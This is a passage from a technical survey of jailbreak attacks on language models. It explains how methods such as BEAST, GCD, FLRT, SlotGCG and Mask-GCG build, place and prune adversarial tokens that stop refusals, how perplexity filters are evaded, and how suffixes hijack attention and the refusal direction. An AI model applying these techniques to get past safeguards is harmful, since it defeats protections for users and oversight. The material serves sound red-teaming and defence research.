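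AutoDAN needs about as much computation as GCG for a single request. Its rounds get slower as the suffix grows, taking twice as long as a GCG round at 100 to 150 tokens, but on Vicuna it usually reached its best success rate within 50 tokens. GCG is faster when optimising for many requests because it can add the requests gradually.

BEAST, the attack introduced in *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues, 2024), does not use the gradient. It keeps k versions of a suffix, extends each with k different tokens drawn from the model's predictions, measures the loss of all k² results and keeps the best k. With k = 15 and a 40-token suffix, this takes about 8,800 loss measurements, compared with 256,000 in a full GCG run.

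A larger k lets BEAST try tokens beyond the model's most likely continuations, which makes the suffix less readable and the attack slower but more successful. On Vicuna-7B, raising k from 3 to 15 increased the success rate from 66% to 98% and the attack time from ten seconds to 2.65 minutes. Because k sets both the number of versions of the suffix and the number of tokens tried for each, these results don't show which of the two matters more.

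BEAST did poorly on Llama 2, with a success rate of 9% after one minute and 12% after two, possibly because the most useful tokens are unlikely continuations on this model and BEAST rarely proposes them. Drawing tokens from the model's predictions also didn't guarantee plausible text. When Sadasivan and colleagues excluded prompts with a higher perplexity than any plain AdvBench request, the one-minute success rate on Vicuna-7B fell from 89% to 70%.

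These success rates are generous because an attack counted as successful if any of five replies contained no refusal phrase. By this standard, BEAST succeeded 82% of the time on Vicuna-13B after one minute. Boreiko and colleagues measured a 32% success rate on the same model using HarmBench requests, a trained judge and a system message that stressed safety.

### Candidates from a diffusion model

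AutoDAN and BEAST choose each token using only the text before it, so they can't easily revise the middle of a prompt. A diffusion language model learns to fill in masked tokens at any position from the text on both sides. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026) uses such a model to propose replacements. Readable attacks often reword a request so much that the target model answers a harmless question instead, and the method was meant to avoid this.

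Greedy Coordinate Diffusion (GCD) writes the whole prompt, starting from 80 masked positions. In each round, it selects a quarter of the positions and takes the diffusion model's 32 most likely tokens for each. It tests a tenth of these 640 candidates, scoring each by the token-forcing loss combined with a perplexity penalty. The attacked model can't process masks, so the diffusion model first fills any remaining masks in a single step. GCD then keeps the best new token and discards the tokens that temporarily filled the other masks. It needs the attacked model's output probabilities but not its gradients.

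The drafts make each round slower, at 4.6 seconds instead of 1.8 on Llama-3-8B, but they raised the success rate there from 64.6% to 85.4%. The researchers tested GCD on 48 requests from the benchmark JailbreakBench:

| Model | GCG success | GCD success | GCD average perplexity | GCD average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 85.4% | 78 | 16 min |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.8% | 97.9% | 105 | 9 min |
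| Mistral-7B | 77.1% | 100% | 44 | 5 min |
| Llama-3-70B | 4.2% | 70.8% | 66 | 37 min |

A perplexity limit that 90% of ordinary prompts met left GCD's success rates unchanged and reduced GCG's to zero.

The source of the candidates only partly explains the gap between the two attacks. Each attack ran for at most an hour on models compressed to 4-bit weights. On the uncompressed Llama-3-8B, GCG succeeded 25% of the time. GCD also keeps searching after its first success, scores complete replies with a judging model and selects one prompt from a pool of at least eight. Unlike GCG, it can also change the request itself.

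Two further experiments on Llama-3-8B show how much the diffusion model contributes by itself. When GCD chose among the proposed tokens at random instead of by their loss, it never produced the target opening. When GCD ran without the perplexity penalty, the average perplexity rose from 78 to 949, and the success rate within the limit fell from 85.4% to 16.7%. GCG-reg, which had a penalty but few plausible candidates, also did poorly within its limit, so a readable attack seems to need both plausible candidates and a penalty.

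### A common limit on plausibility

These studies used different language models to compute perplexity and set different limits, which makes the costs of readability hard to compare. Boreiko and colleagues propose one measure for all attacks, based on how often pairs of tokens occur together. They counted the pairs in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text. The estimated probability of token b after token a is

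P(b | a) = C(a, b) / C(a),

where C is the number of occurrences. If "green" occurs 1,000 times and "tea" follows it 50 times, the probability of "tea" is 0.05. Adding one to every pair's count prevents unseen pairs from having a probability of zero.

This is a bigram model, or an N-gram model with N = 2. The perplexity of eight consecutive tokens is the geometric mean of 1/P over their seven adjacent pairs. A prompt is within the limit if every eight-token window in it has a perplexity below 38,276. The researchers chose this limit so that 99.9% of ordinary text would pass.

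Suppose 1/P is 100 for common pairs and a billion for very rare ones. A window with one rare pair has a perplexity of 1,000, one with two has 10,000, and one with three has 100,000. The limit therefore allows an occasional rare pair but not several close together.

The researchers tested five attacks on 300 HarmBench requests and ten models. They ran each attack in its original form, then in a version that accepted only candidates within the limit. PAIR has another language model rewrite the request. The random search, known as PRS, puts a handwritten template around the request and tries random replacements in a suffix.

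| Attack | Llama-2-7B, no limit | Llama-2-7B, within limit | Ten-model average, no limit | Ten-model average, within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 82% | 63% | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 36% | 24% | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN (evolutionary) | 1% | 0% | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | 4% | 2% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 3% | 5% | 10% | 10% |

The limit stopped nearly all prompts from the original GCG and random search, but those searches ignored the limit, so they give a poor estimate of what attacks can achieve under it. When the same attacks searched within the limit, their success rates fell by only four and seven percentage points on average, and they still beat the attacks designed to produce readable text.

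The random search uses no gradient, so its candidate set resembles GCG's with k = V, where the whole vocabulary is allowed. It still did much better than GCG, but its handwritten template may account for much of the difference, so the result is weak evidence about the value of a gradient shortlist.

In tests by Boreiko and colleagues on 50 requests against Llama-2-7B, the random search succeeded 90% of the time without a limit. Within the bigram limit, it succeeded 62% of the time and used about 1.5 times as much computation. Limits based on Llama 2's own perplexity gave the same 62% success rate but required 6.8 times as much computation. They argue that perplexity limits of this kind can make a model look safer only because researchers run out of computing time before they find the attacks that work.

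How much a limit lowers the attack's success rate depends on how strict it is. The bigram limit excludes 0.1% of ordinary text and the one in the AutoDAN experiments excluded 10%, which helps to explain why GCG's success rate fell so much more there. When the researchers tightened the bigram limit to exclude 5% of ordinary text, the random search rarely exceeded 25% success on Llama-2-7B. The bigram measure is also lenient because a chain of common pairs can pass without making sense as a sentence.

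The limit rejects much ordinary text in other languages as well as gibberish, because most of the counted text is English. When the researchers translated the HarmBench requests, it rejected 68.7% of the Finnish translations and 29.0% of the German ones, compared with 0.3% of the English originals.

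## Inserting and deleting tokens during the search

GCG fixes the length of the suffix before the search and then only replaces tokens. An attack that could also insert and delete tokens might drop useless ones, or improve a suffix that no single replacement can improve. The gradient helps much less with these edits, because an empty slot has no one-hot vector and a deletion shifts every later token.

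### Chains of replacements

As described earlier, HotFlip treats both edits as chains of replacements, because the later letters have to shift. The classifier it attacks gives each word a fixed number of places and fills the unused ones with blanks, so the length of the chain depends on where the edit falls. With the five-letter word "table" and six places, the edits look like this:

| Edit | Contents of the six places | Replacements |
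|---|---|---|
| None | t a b l e _ | 0 |
| Replace "t" with "c" | c a b l e _ | 1 |
| Insert "s" at the front | s t a b l e | 6 |
| Delete "t" | a b l e _ _ | 5 |
| Insert "s" at the end | t a b l e s | 1 |

(The HotFlip experiments barred edits that produce a known word, but known words are easier to follow here.)

The predicted change for an edit is the sum of the predicted changes for its replacements. Since longer chains have longer vectors, Ebrahimi and colleagues divide the sum by the vector's length, √(2N), where N is the number of replacements. Suppose the predicted increase in loss is 1.5 for "cable", which takes one replacement, and 3 for "stable", which takes six. The scores are 1.5/√2 = 1.06 and 3/√12 = 0.87, so HotFlip chooses "cable", although its predicted effect is half as large.

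In the news experiments, about 80% of HotFlip's edits were replacements, and deletions were twice as common as insertions. Insertions and deletions took longer to generate than replacements, by a factor equal to the maximum word length. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore used only replacements when they trained a classifier on attacked texts to make it more robust.

The chain in HotFlip stops at the end of the word, but a language model reads the whole prompt as one row of tokens, so the chain must run to the end of the prompt. Inserting a token at slot 10 of a 300-token prompt takes 291 replacements. The limit on the true change given earlier allows an error proportional to the squared length of the step. If all the replacements are about equally long, the allowed error is 291 times as large as for one replacement. The chain also describes the edit poorly, because the model still reads the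 same 300 tokens in the same order, with one added.

An earlier attack on text classifiers, described in *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2017), used gradients only to find candidate phrases and relied on handwritten rules to make the edits. Phrases with large gradients in the training data suggested what to insert, and those in the text under attack suggested where to edit. Inserting "historic" into an article about a stock exchange changed the label from "Company" (99.7% confidence) to "Building" (88.6%). Deleting "British" from an article about a television series cut the confidence in "Film" from 95.5% to 60.5% but left the label unchanged. Liang and colleagues did not need to estimate the effect of an insertion, because they could run the classifier on the edited text.

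### Inserting a placeholder first

Another workaround is to insert a fixed placeholder token, which does have a one-hot vector, and then replace it with a better one. GCG does this once, at the start, with a row of exclamation marks. AutoDAN, the attack by Zhu and colleagues that produces readable text, does it for every new token.

With this method, the gradient helps choose which token to insert but not which slot to put it in. Suppose inserting "the" as a placeholder raises the loss from 3.0 to 3.2, and the gradient predicts that replacing "the" with "old" would lower it by 0.6. The estimated effect of inserting "old" is then −0.4, but the attacker has to run the model on the longer text to measure the initial 0.2 increase. Comparing all 21 slots of a 20-token suffix takes 21 forward and 21 backward passes, while one of each is enough to estimate the effect of every possible replacement.

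The choice of placeholder can also affect the search. Thompson and Sklar report that a row of exclamation marks was a poor starting point for their method.

### Estimating the effect of a deletion

For deletions, there is a more direct estimate. Multiply a token's embedding e by a weight w, which is normally 1. When w reaches 0, the embedding contributes nothing. If g is the gradient with respect to the embedding, the loss changes with w at a rate of g·e, so lowering w from 1 to 0 gives a predicted change of

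ΔL ≈ −g·e.

*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) used the same product, with the model's confidence in place of the loss, to measure how much each word matters to a model's answer. One forward and one backward pass give an estimate for every word, whereas testing the deletions exactly takes a forward pass for each. Both methods selected the same words to remove on the paper's models, which answered questions about passages and pictures and compared the meanings of sentences.

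GCG already computes these numbers. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) shows that g·e is the derivative with respect to the word's own one-hot entry. GCG leaves this term out when it ranks replacements. MAGIC considers only positions where this derivative is positive, so it selects tokens whose deletion should lower the loss, but it replaces them instead of deleting them.

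The estimate can be badly wrong about the size of the effect. The toy loss used earlier was L(x, y) = 3 + 0.5(x − 1) − y + 0.5y². If the current token is c, at (1, 3), the gradient is (0.5, 2), and the predicted change in loss from moving the embedding to (0, 0) is −6.5. The actual change is −2, from 4.5 to 2.5.

Even an exact calculation of the effect of setting a token's embedding to zero would not give the effect of deleting the token. A token with a zero embedding still occupies its position, and the model can still attend to it. Deleting the token moves every later token one position earlier, and the formula does not account for this shift.

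The projected gradient descent attack by Geisler and colleagues comes closer to a real deletion by applying the weight to attention instead. Each token has a weight between 0 and 1 that scales the attention it receives. If two tokens would otherwise receive equal attention, weights of 1 and 0.25 change their shares to 80% and 20%. When a token's weight is 0, other tokens can't attend to it. The search adjusts these weights by gradient descent, so it can remove a token gradually or bring one back. But masking a token doesn't by itself move the later ones, so this method leaves out the shift too.

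Variable length added little in Geisler and colleagues' test on Vicuna. It lowered the average loss from 0.092 to 0.085, with standard errors of 0.014 and 0.010, so the difference could easily be due to chance. They expect it to be more useful for finding readable prompts.

Deleting several tokens using one gradient is risky, because each deletion changes the importance of the remaining words. Feng and colleagues repeatedly removed the word with the lowest estimated importance as long as the model's answer stayed the same. "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", while the model's confidence in the correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. The shortened questions about passages averaged 2.3 words, and human accuracy on them fell from 80.6% to 31.7%. In another example, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after a single deletion. The researchers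 had measured importance in that example by removing each word, so the change was not an error in the gradient estimate.

### Character edits in translation

*On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018) extended HotFlip's edit vectors to models that translate French, German and Czech into English. It also added swaps of neighbouring letters, which are chains of two replacements. Dividing by the length of the chain made little difference here.

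They checked the estimate directly only for replacements. In each word of the German test sentences, they made the replacement the estimate ranked highest, then compared the predicted and true increases in loss. The rank correlation was 0.61, so the estimate is useful for ranking edits but far from exact.

A second experiment compared gradient-guided edits with random ones. Each attack made one edit of a given type per word, and the researchers scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. Unaltered text scored between 26 and 38. The table gives average scores over the three languages. A lower score means a stronger attack.

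| Edit | Gradient-guided | Random | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | 4.4 | 6.6 | 2.3 |
| Insert | 4.4 | 5.0 | 0.6 |
| Delete | 5.6 | 6.1 | 0.4 |
| Swap | 5.3 | 5.3 | 0.0 |

The gradient helped much more with replacements than with the other edits, as one would expect if the estimate is worse for chains. But the evidence is weak, because one random edit per word already ruined the translations, leaving little room for a better attack to do more damage. Ebrahimi and colleagues make the same objection to this kind of test. They attribute the large difference for replacements to the number of characters available, since a random attack rarely picks the best one. However, an insertion also requires choosing a character, and the difference was small for insertions.

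The gradient had a clearer advantage when the attack had to remove one particular word from the translation and leave the rest intact. On French, successful gradient-guided attacks changed 1.9 characters on average, while random ones changed 7.7. Both attacks could use all four types of edit, so the result doesn't show whether the gradient helped with insertions and deletions.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also improved on HotFlip's search. They ranked each partial attack by its true loss so far plus the estimated change in loss from the next edit, instead of adding up the estimates for every step.

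### Charmer: exact tests of character edits

Charmer, the attack by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, makes insertions and deletions as easily as replacements because it does not use gradients in its main version. It relies on the notation described earlier, in which blanks between letters turn every edit into a replacement. Each step has two stages:

1. Put a space at each of the 2L + 1 places in turn, or a blank where there is already a space, and measure the loss. Keep the 20 places with the highest loss.
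2. Try every character in the alphabet, and the blank, at each of those places. Keep the version with the highest loss.

In a set of film reviews, a sentence has about 214 places to edit on average. With an alphabet of 60 characters, testing every character in every place would take about 13,000 runs of the model per step, while Charmer's two stages take about 1,430. Charmer made BERT, a small language model, misclassify every review it had originally classified correctly, using 1.47 edits on average.

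The researchers also built a gradient version. It represents each possible edited sentence by its embeddings, blends them all using weights adjusted by gradients, and finally picks the sentence with the largest weight. Because each sentence is tokenised after the edit, it needs no chain of replacements. But the embeddings are blended position by position, so an insertion can cause unrelated tokens from two sentences to be blended.

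The gradient version was faster on all five data sets but less successful. Its success rate was 86.9% on news items, compared with 98.5% for the main version, and 72.6% on a set of sentence pairs, compared with 97.0%. It also needed more edits on four of the five data sets.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues then tried Charmer on aligned models, using the first 50 AdvBench requests and judging success by word matching. Here the search maximised the probability of the usual target opening. Distances are measured in characters.

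| Model | GCG success | GCG edit distance | Charmer success | Charmer edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 100% | 35.3 | 100% | 3.4 |
| Guanaco-7B | 100% | 55.3 | 100% | 5.0 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 86% | 76.7 | 94% | 28.0 |

Charmer was also faster on all three models. The difference in edit distance is partly due to GCG's design, which adds a whole suffix without minimizing its length. More seriously, Charmer can edit the request itself. Changing one letter can turn a question about "tea" into one about "sea", and word matching would count an answer to the new question as a success. The experiment shows that a search without gradients can reach the target with few character edits, but not how often the model answered the original request.

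### FLRT: random edits and longer prompts

FLRT, by Thompson and Sklar, inserts and deletes whole tokens. Each candidate differs from the current prompt by one random edit, which deletes, inserts or replaces a token, or adds one at the end. When an edit needs a new token, a language model proposes several that are likely at that point, and the method picks one at random. These proposals don't use the gradient. The attack still requires white-box access because the attacker has to train a copy of the model to comply.

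The method stops inserting tokens when the prompt reaches a maximum length and stops deleting them when it reaches a minimum. It also keeps a list of the best prompts found so far and continues from the best one it has not yet explored, which prevents the rises in loss that can occur in GCG.

To test the effect of length, Thompson and Sklar started searches from prompts of different lengths and let each prompt grow or shrink by at most 10%. They ran the searches until the loss stopped improving and averaged five runs per length. Longer prompts reached a lower loss. That loss combined the attack's effectiveness with the prompt's readability, averaged over its tokens. Part of the improvement may have come from readability, because tokens are easier to predict when more text comes before them. The experiment compares lengths rather than types of edit, so it doesn't show that insertions and deletions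 improve the search.

FLRT's success rates on AdvBench were high, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Model | Success rate | Perplexity of the full prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 99.4% | 13 |
| Llama-2-7B | 96.0% | 33 |
| Llama-3-8B | 93.5% | 33 |
| Phi-3-mini | 95.4% | 287 |

Each search ran for 1,400 rounds and tested 16 candidates per round, or about 22,400 in total, compared with 256,000 in a full GCG run. However, Thompson and Sklar changed the loss, the source of the tokens, the length and the set of edits together, and did not test the edits separately. The success rates therefore show that an attack can be very effective without gradient-guided proposals, but not how much of the success comes from insertions and deletions.

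They did measure the effect of cutting a finished prompt. One prompt, with text both before and after the request, worked on 90% of new requests to Llama 2. Cutting the end of the prefix lowered this to 76%, and a deeper cut to 54%. Without any prefix the rate was 43%, and without the suffix it was 1%. The search had optimised all the parts together, so large cuts would probably lower the rate even if some individual tokens were useless.

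### Mask-GCG: learning which tokens to delete

Mu, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-GCG*, looked for useless tokens in GCG suffixes. They multiply the embedding of each suffix token by a learned weight pᵢ between 0 and 1 and minimise

token-forcing loss + λ × (average of the weights).

The second term pushes every weight down, and λ sets its strength. The derivative with respect to pᵢ is g·eᵢ + λ/L, where L is the number of suffix tokens. Gradient descent therefore lowers a token's weight when deleting the token is estimated to reduce the loss or raise it by less than λ/L (−g·eᵢ < λ/L). The method deletes a token once its weight drops below a threshold, and puts it back if the measured loss goes up.

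Mu and colleagues tested the method on 50 AdvBench requests, with word matching as the judge.

| Model | Suffix length | Share removed | Success, GCG | Success, Mask-GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 20 | 5.8% | 58% | 68% |
| Llama-2-7B | 30 | 9.9% | 64% | 62% |
| Vicuna-7B | 20 | 1.4% | 98% | 96% |
| Vicuna-7B | 30 | 2.1% | 100% | 96% |
| Llama-2-13B | 20 | 5.2% | 74% | 66% |
| Llama-2-13B | 30 | 10.5% | 80% | 76% |
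| Average | 20 | 4.1% | 77% | 77% |
| Average | 30 | 7.5% | 81% | 78% |

On average, the method removed less than one token from a 20-token suffix and a little over two from a 30-token one. The largest cut shortened a suffix from 30 tokens to 18. Success rates rose in some cases and fell in others, and the changes were within the margin of error for 50 requests, so pruning on this scale had no clear effect.

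The small share of tokens removed suggests that most tokens in a GCG suffix contribute something, but it may also be partly due to the rule for restoring tokens, which keeps any token whose deletion raises the loss at all, even if the attack would still have succeeded without it. Mu and colleagues don't compare the learned weights with exact tests of every deletion. For a 20-token suffix, those tests would take only 20 forward passes, compared with the 512 that GCG already runs in every round.

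Mask-GCG cut the average attack time by about 17%. The saving seems more likely to come from updating high-weight tokens more often than from the smaller search space, which is Mu and colleagues' explanation. Removing one token in 20 saves little computation when the number of candidates per round stays the same.

### The gradient's role in practice

Most attacks derived from GCG still don't insert or delete tokens during the search. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) describes recent work as improving the objective, the starting point, the generation of suffixes or their placement, and its own method keeps GCG's local search. Attacks that add tokens one at a time can work without the gradient. *AdvPrompter* (2024), which trains a language model to write readable suffixes, chooses each new token using that model's predictions and the attacked model's output probabilities. It tests 48 candidates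 per token, compared with about 2,048 for AutoDAN, and concludes that token gradients are "not crucial". Before training, however, its search found worse suffixes than AutoDAN did.

The gradient therefore guides insertion only in part. The attacker or a fixed rule usually chooses the slot, and the gradient may then help choose the token. For deletion, the gradient can estimate the effect of removing a token, and Mask-GCG uses this estimate. But testing every deletion in a short suffix takes so few forward passes that the estimate saves little computation. It would save more in a prompt of several thousand tokens, where testing every deletion takes thousands of forward passes.

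## Adversarial tokens before, inside or after the request

Most attacks put the adversarial tokens after the request, but an attacker can use the same search to optimise a prefix or tokens scattered through the request.

### What changes with a prefix

In most chat models, the internal state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. A suffix therefore can't change the states at the request's tokens. In "water the tomato plants today", the state at "plants" is the same as it would be without "today". The suffix affects only what follows it, namely the chat template's closing markers and the reply. A prefix can affect the state at every token of the request, as "never" can in "never water the tomato plants".

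A prefix is also further from the start of the reply, because the whole request comes between them, while only a few template markers separate a suffix from the reply. Testing each candidate prefix takes more computation too, because the attacker has to process the request again each time. With a suffix, the attacker can process the request once and reuse the result for every candidate. The extra computation is small for a one-line request but large for a long document.

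In some classifiers, an attack's success depends heavily on how close the adversarial tokens are to the end of the input. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) describes GCG attacks on a language model trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The attacks succeeded 97% of the time with a suffix, 58% with tokens near the end of the text and 26% with a prefix. The paper attributes this to the classifier taking its answer from the state at the last token. A chat model similarly computes the first token of its reply from the state at the last template marker, so one might expect suffixes to work best there too.

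### Prefixes and suffixes on five models

Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (*Beyond Suffixes*, 2026) tested this on 100 AdvBench requests. They ran GCG once with the adversarial tokens after the request and once with them before it, then moved each finished set of tokens to the other position and tested it again. A reply counted as a success only if GPT-4 gave it the highest harmfulness score. In the "either place" columns, a request counts as broken if the same tokens worked in at least one position.

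| Model | Prefix | Prefix tokens, either place | Suffix | Suffix tokens, either place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 10% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 61% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral-7B | 71% | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| Llama-2-7B | 35% | 36% | 40% | 41% |
| Vicuna-7B | 83% | 99% | 91% | 97% |

Neither the prefix nor the suffix is better on every model. The prefix averages 51.8% and the suffix 56.2%, a much smaller gap than in the sentiment classifier. The suffix's lead on Mistral is far too large to be due to chance. The prefix's lead on Qwen is about twice its standard error, and the differences on DeepSeek and Llama are well within the margin of error.

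Eddoubi and colleagues correctly conclude that testing one position overestimates a model's robustness, but their "either place" columns compare two tries with one. By the formula for repeated tries given earlier, two separate suffix searches with a 40% chance each would break 64% of requests. The real gain would be smaller, because some requests are harder than others. Still, moving the finished tokens on Llama added just one request out of 100, so a new search would probably have been a better second try there. Moving the tokens took far less computation, though, since it needed only one extra reply.

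Vicuna shows the opposite pattern, most clearly with tokens optimised on the other four models. As suffixes, these tokens worked on 15% to 25% of requests to Vicuna. When success in either position counted, the figures rose to between 52% and 73%. Prefixes from the same four models worked on 48% to 54% of requests without being moved. Vicuna may refuse less often when odd text comes before a request, whatever the text is. The experiment did not include a control with random tokens in front of the request, which would test this explanation.

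Some prompts need adversarial tokens both before and after the request. When Thompson and Sklar removed parts of the FLRT prompt described earlier, the attack did far worse without its suffix than without its prefix, though the search had optimised the two together.

### Searching every slot

An attacker can also insert tokens inside the request. In a pilot study for SlotGCG, Jeong and colleagues inserted five adversarial tokens at one slot in an AdvBench request and ran 100 rounds of GCG against Llama-2-7B, repeating this for every slot in 50 requests. The slot with the lowest final loss varied between requests and was never the one at the end.

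Some of this variation must be noise. A request of 12 tokens has 13 slots, and noise will give one of them the lowest loss even if all are equally good. But in that case the end would have the lowest loss on about four requests out of 50, and the chance that it never did would be only about 2%. The pilot is therefore fair evidence that the end is a poor slot for a short search on this model, and weaker evidence that each request has its own best slot. It also measured only the loss, which can be low when the model doesn't answer.

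Running a separate search for every slot takes too much computation for a real attack, so SlotGCG estimates the value of each slot in advance:

1. Insert a probe token into every slot and run the model once.
2. Score each slot by adding up the attention that its probe token receives from the template markers after the user's text, across the upper half of the model's layers.
3. Divide the budget of adversarial tokens among the slots, giving more to those with higher scores.
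4. Run GCG on all the inserted tokens together.

The share of slot s is

share(s) = exp(score(s)/T) / Σ exp(score(u)/T),

where the sum runs over all slots u, and T, which is 8 in the experiments, controls how evenly the tokens spread. Suppose the two-token request "water plants" has scores of 8, 16 and 24 for its three slots. The shares are 9%, 24% and 67%. With 20 tokens, that gives 1.8, 4.9 and 13.3, which the method rounds to 2, 5 and 13. The first three steps take about 0.2 seconds.

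In the pilot, slots that received more attention tended to reach a lower loss. Attention scores before and after optimisation had correlations between 0.4 and 0.9 for most requests, so a slot's attention depends largely on its position and not only on the tokens the search puts there.

### What spreading the tokens achieves

Jeong and colleagues compared SlotGCG with ordinary GCG on 50 requests, using 20 adversarial tokens and up to 500 rounds each. The search stopped once GPT-4 judged a reply harmful, and the researchers then checked the accepted replies by hand.

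| Model | GCG, checked by hand | SlotGCG, checked by hand | GCG, GPT-4 alone | SlotGCG, GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52% | 80% | 66% | 96% |
| Llama-2-13B | 58% | 78% | 66% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 82% | 62% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 86% | 98% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | 80% | 86% | 94% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 68% | 98% | 98% |
| Average | 66.7% | 80.0% | 80.7% | 94.7% |

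(Other tables in the paper give 82% instead of 80% for SlotGCG on Llama-2-7B.)

All the large gains are on Llama models. This doesn't show that the tokens' position is unimportant on Mistral and Qwen, because with ordinary GCG the judge, GPT-4, had already accepted a reply to 98% of the requests. Most of the remaining failures were replies that GPT-4 had wrongly accepted, which ended the search too early, and a better choice of position can't correct those mistakes.

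The gain on Llama-2-7B is unlikely to be luck, since over five random seeds GCG succeeded on 44% to 68% of requests and SlotGCG on 70% to 86%. SlotGCG was also faster, averaging about 41 rounds per success compared with GCG's 138. Spreading the tokens raised the average success rate of four other attacks, including AttnGCG (from 61.7% to 86.3%) and I-GCG (from 73.0% to 85.7%). It also helps against defences designed for suffixes.

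It is less clear why SlotGCG's placement works. Slots lie between tokens, so an insertion can split a word. If the tokenizer divides "tomato" into "tom" and "ato", the model may receive "tom!ato". This could hide the words that normally lead to a refusal, so the benefit may come from damaging the request rather than from the attention that the new tokens receive. One of the paper's measurements fits both explanations. Inserting 20 random tokens into Llama-2-7B's input changed the most likely first token of the reply in 30% of trials with SlotGCG's placement and in 6% with all the tokens at the end.

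Random slots would be the natural control, and Jeong and colleagues did try them. Successful attacks with random slots reached a lower loss than ordinary GCG, in fewer rounds. But that comparison leaves out the random placements that failed, so it may make the method look better than it is. Tests with different values of T give some support for the attention score. At high values, which spread the tokens almost evenly, the insertions broke up important words and the model often went off topic.

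The advantage also seems to depend on fitting the slots to each request. The researchers optimised one set of tokens for many requests on Vicuna and mapped the tokens' slots to each new request by relative position. The success rate was 63.4%, compared with 70.1% for a shared suffix.

### Editing the request in a diffusion model

The contrast between prefixes and suffixes should be weaker in a diffusion language model, where a suffix can change how the model processes the request. Neyroud and Corley (2026), in *GCG Attack on a Diffusion LLM*, attacked one such model, LLaDA. Their "prefix attack" replaces tokens within the request itself rather than adding any before it, and runs for only five rounds because more changes would destroy the request's meaning.

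On 50 requests, this succeeded much more often than a 20-token suffix, whether the suffix started from random tokens or from the result of an attack on Qwen, an ordinary language model. The suffixes mostly produced repetition, nonsense or unrelated text.

This is weak evidence about the effect of placement. The attack on the request checked the model's reply to every candidate, which gave it up to 125 chances per request, while the suffix attack checked only candidates with a low loss. That difference matters because the loss predicted success poorly. In one set of ten edited versions of a request, the only one that worked had the third-worst loss. Estimating the loss for a diffusion model requires averaging over random choices of which tokens to mask, and the estimates fluctuated from one round to the next. The model was also LLaDA's base version, and attacks on the version trained to follow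 instructions almost always failed.

### How suffixes take over the template markers

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) looked inside the model to find out why a string of gibberish stops a refusal, which success rates can't explain. They optimised 1,200 GCG suffixes on Gemma2-2B, each for a single request, and tried them on 741 harmful instructions. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

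Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between tokens, so the researchers blocked it one route at a time. Of 1,000 attacks that had succeeded, nearly all failed when the template markers that precede the reply were stopped from attending to the suffix. Stopping the reply's own tokens from attending to the suffix only occasionally made a difference.

To check whether the block worked only by preventing the model from writing "Sure", the researchers wrote the affirmative opening themselves and blocked the same route again. With most suffixes, more than 60% of the attacks still failed, so the suffix does more than produce the opening. In the reverse experiment, they copied the attention output at the template markers from a successful attack into a failed one, which made the failed attack succeed in most of 300 cases.

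The next step was to measure how much the suffix contributes at the last marker. The attention output there is a sum of vectors, one from each earlier token. If a is the part that comes from the suffix and t is the total, the suffix's dominance is

(a·t) / (t·t).

If the suffix contributes (3, 1) and the request (1, 1), totaling (4, 2), the suffix's dominance is 14/20 = 0.7 and the request's is 0.3. GCG suffixes scored about 1.5 times as high as other kinds of added text, including handwritten jailbreak instructions. The request's contribution, meanwhile, almost disappeared in the later layers. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this pattern hijacking.

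Suffixes with higher dominance worked on more instructions. The correlation was 0.55 at the layer where it was strongest, and the pattern held among only the attacks that had ended in a refusal. Rewarding attention to the suffix during the search raised the average share of instructions that a suffix worked on from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma2 and from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama 3.1. Shrinking to a tenth of their size the strongest 1% of contributions from the user's text cut the success rate on a set of GCG prompts from 60% to between 9% and 24% on three models.

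These experiments show which route a GCG suffix uses but not what information it carries, because dominance measures only the size of a contribution.

### The refusal direction

One candidate is a direction in the model's internal state. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, recorded the states at the template markers for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted one average from the other:

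r = mean state (harmful) − mean state (harmless).

They did this for every layer and marker and kept the vector that best controlled refusals in a separate test. To remove the direction, they scaled r to length 1 and subtracted the part of each state x that lies along it:

x′ = x − (r·x)r.

Removing the direction r = (1, 0) from x = (3, 2) leaves (0, 2). When the researchers removed the direction at every layer and token, 13 chat models of up to 72 billion parameters stopped refusing most harmful requests. When they added r instead, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

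Arditi and colleagues then examined one adversarial suffix on Qwen 1.8B. On harmful requests, the state at the last token had a large component along r. A random suffix of the same length hardly changed this component, but the adversarial suffix reduced it to about the level of harmless requests. The researchers also identified the eight attention heads (the separate units that compute attention within a layer) that normally contribute most to the refusal direction. With the adversarial suffix in place, these heads attended to the suffix instead of the request.

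This links the two explanations. The template markers normally pick up signs of harm from the request, and a suffix that dominates their attention blocks those signs. But the researchers acknowledge that the support for this link comes from one model and one suffix.

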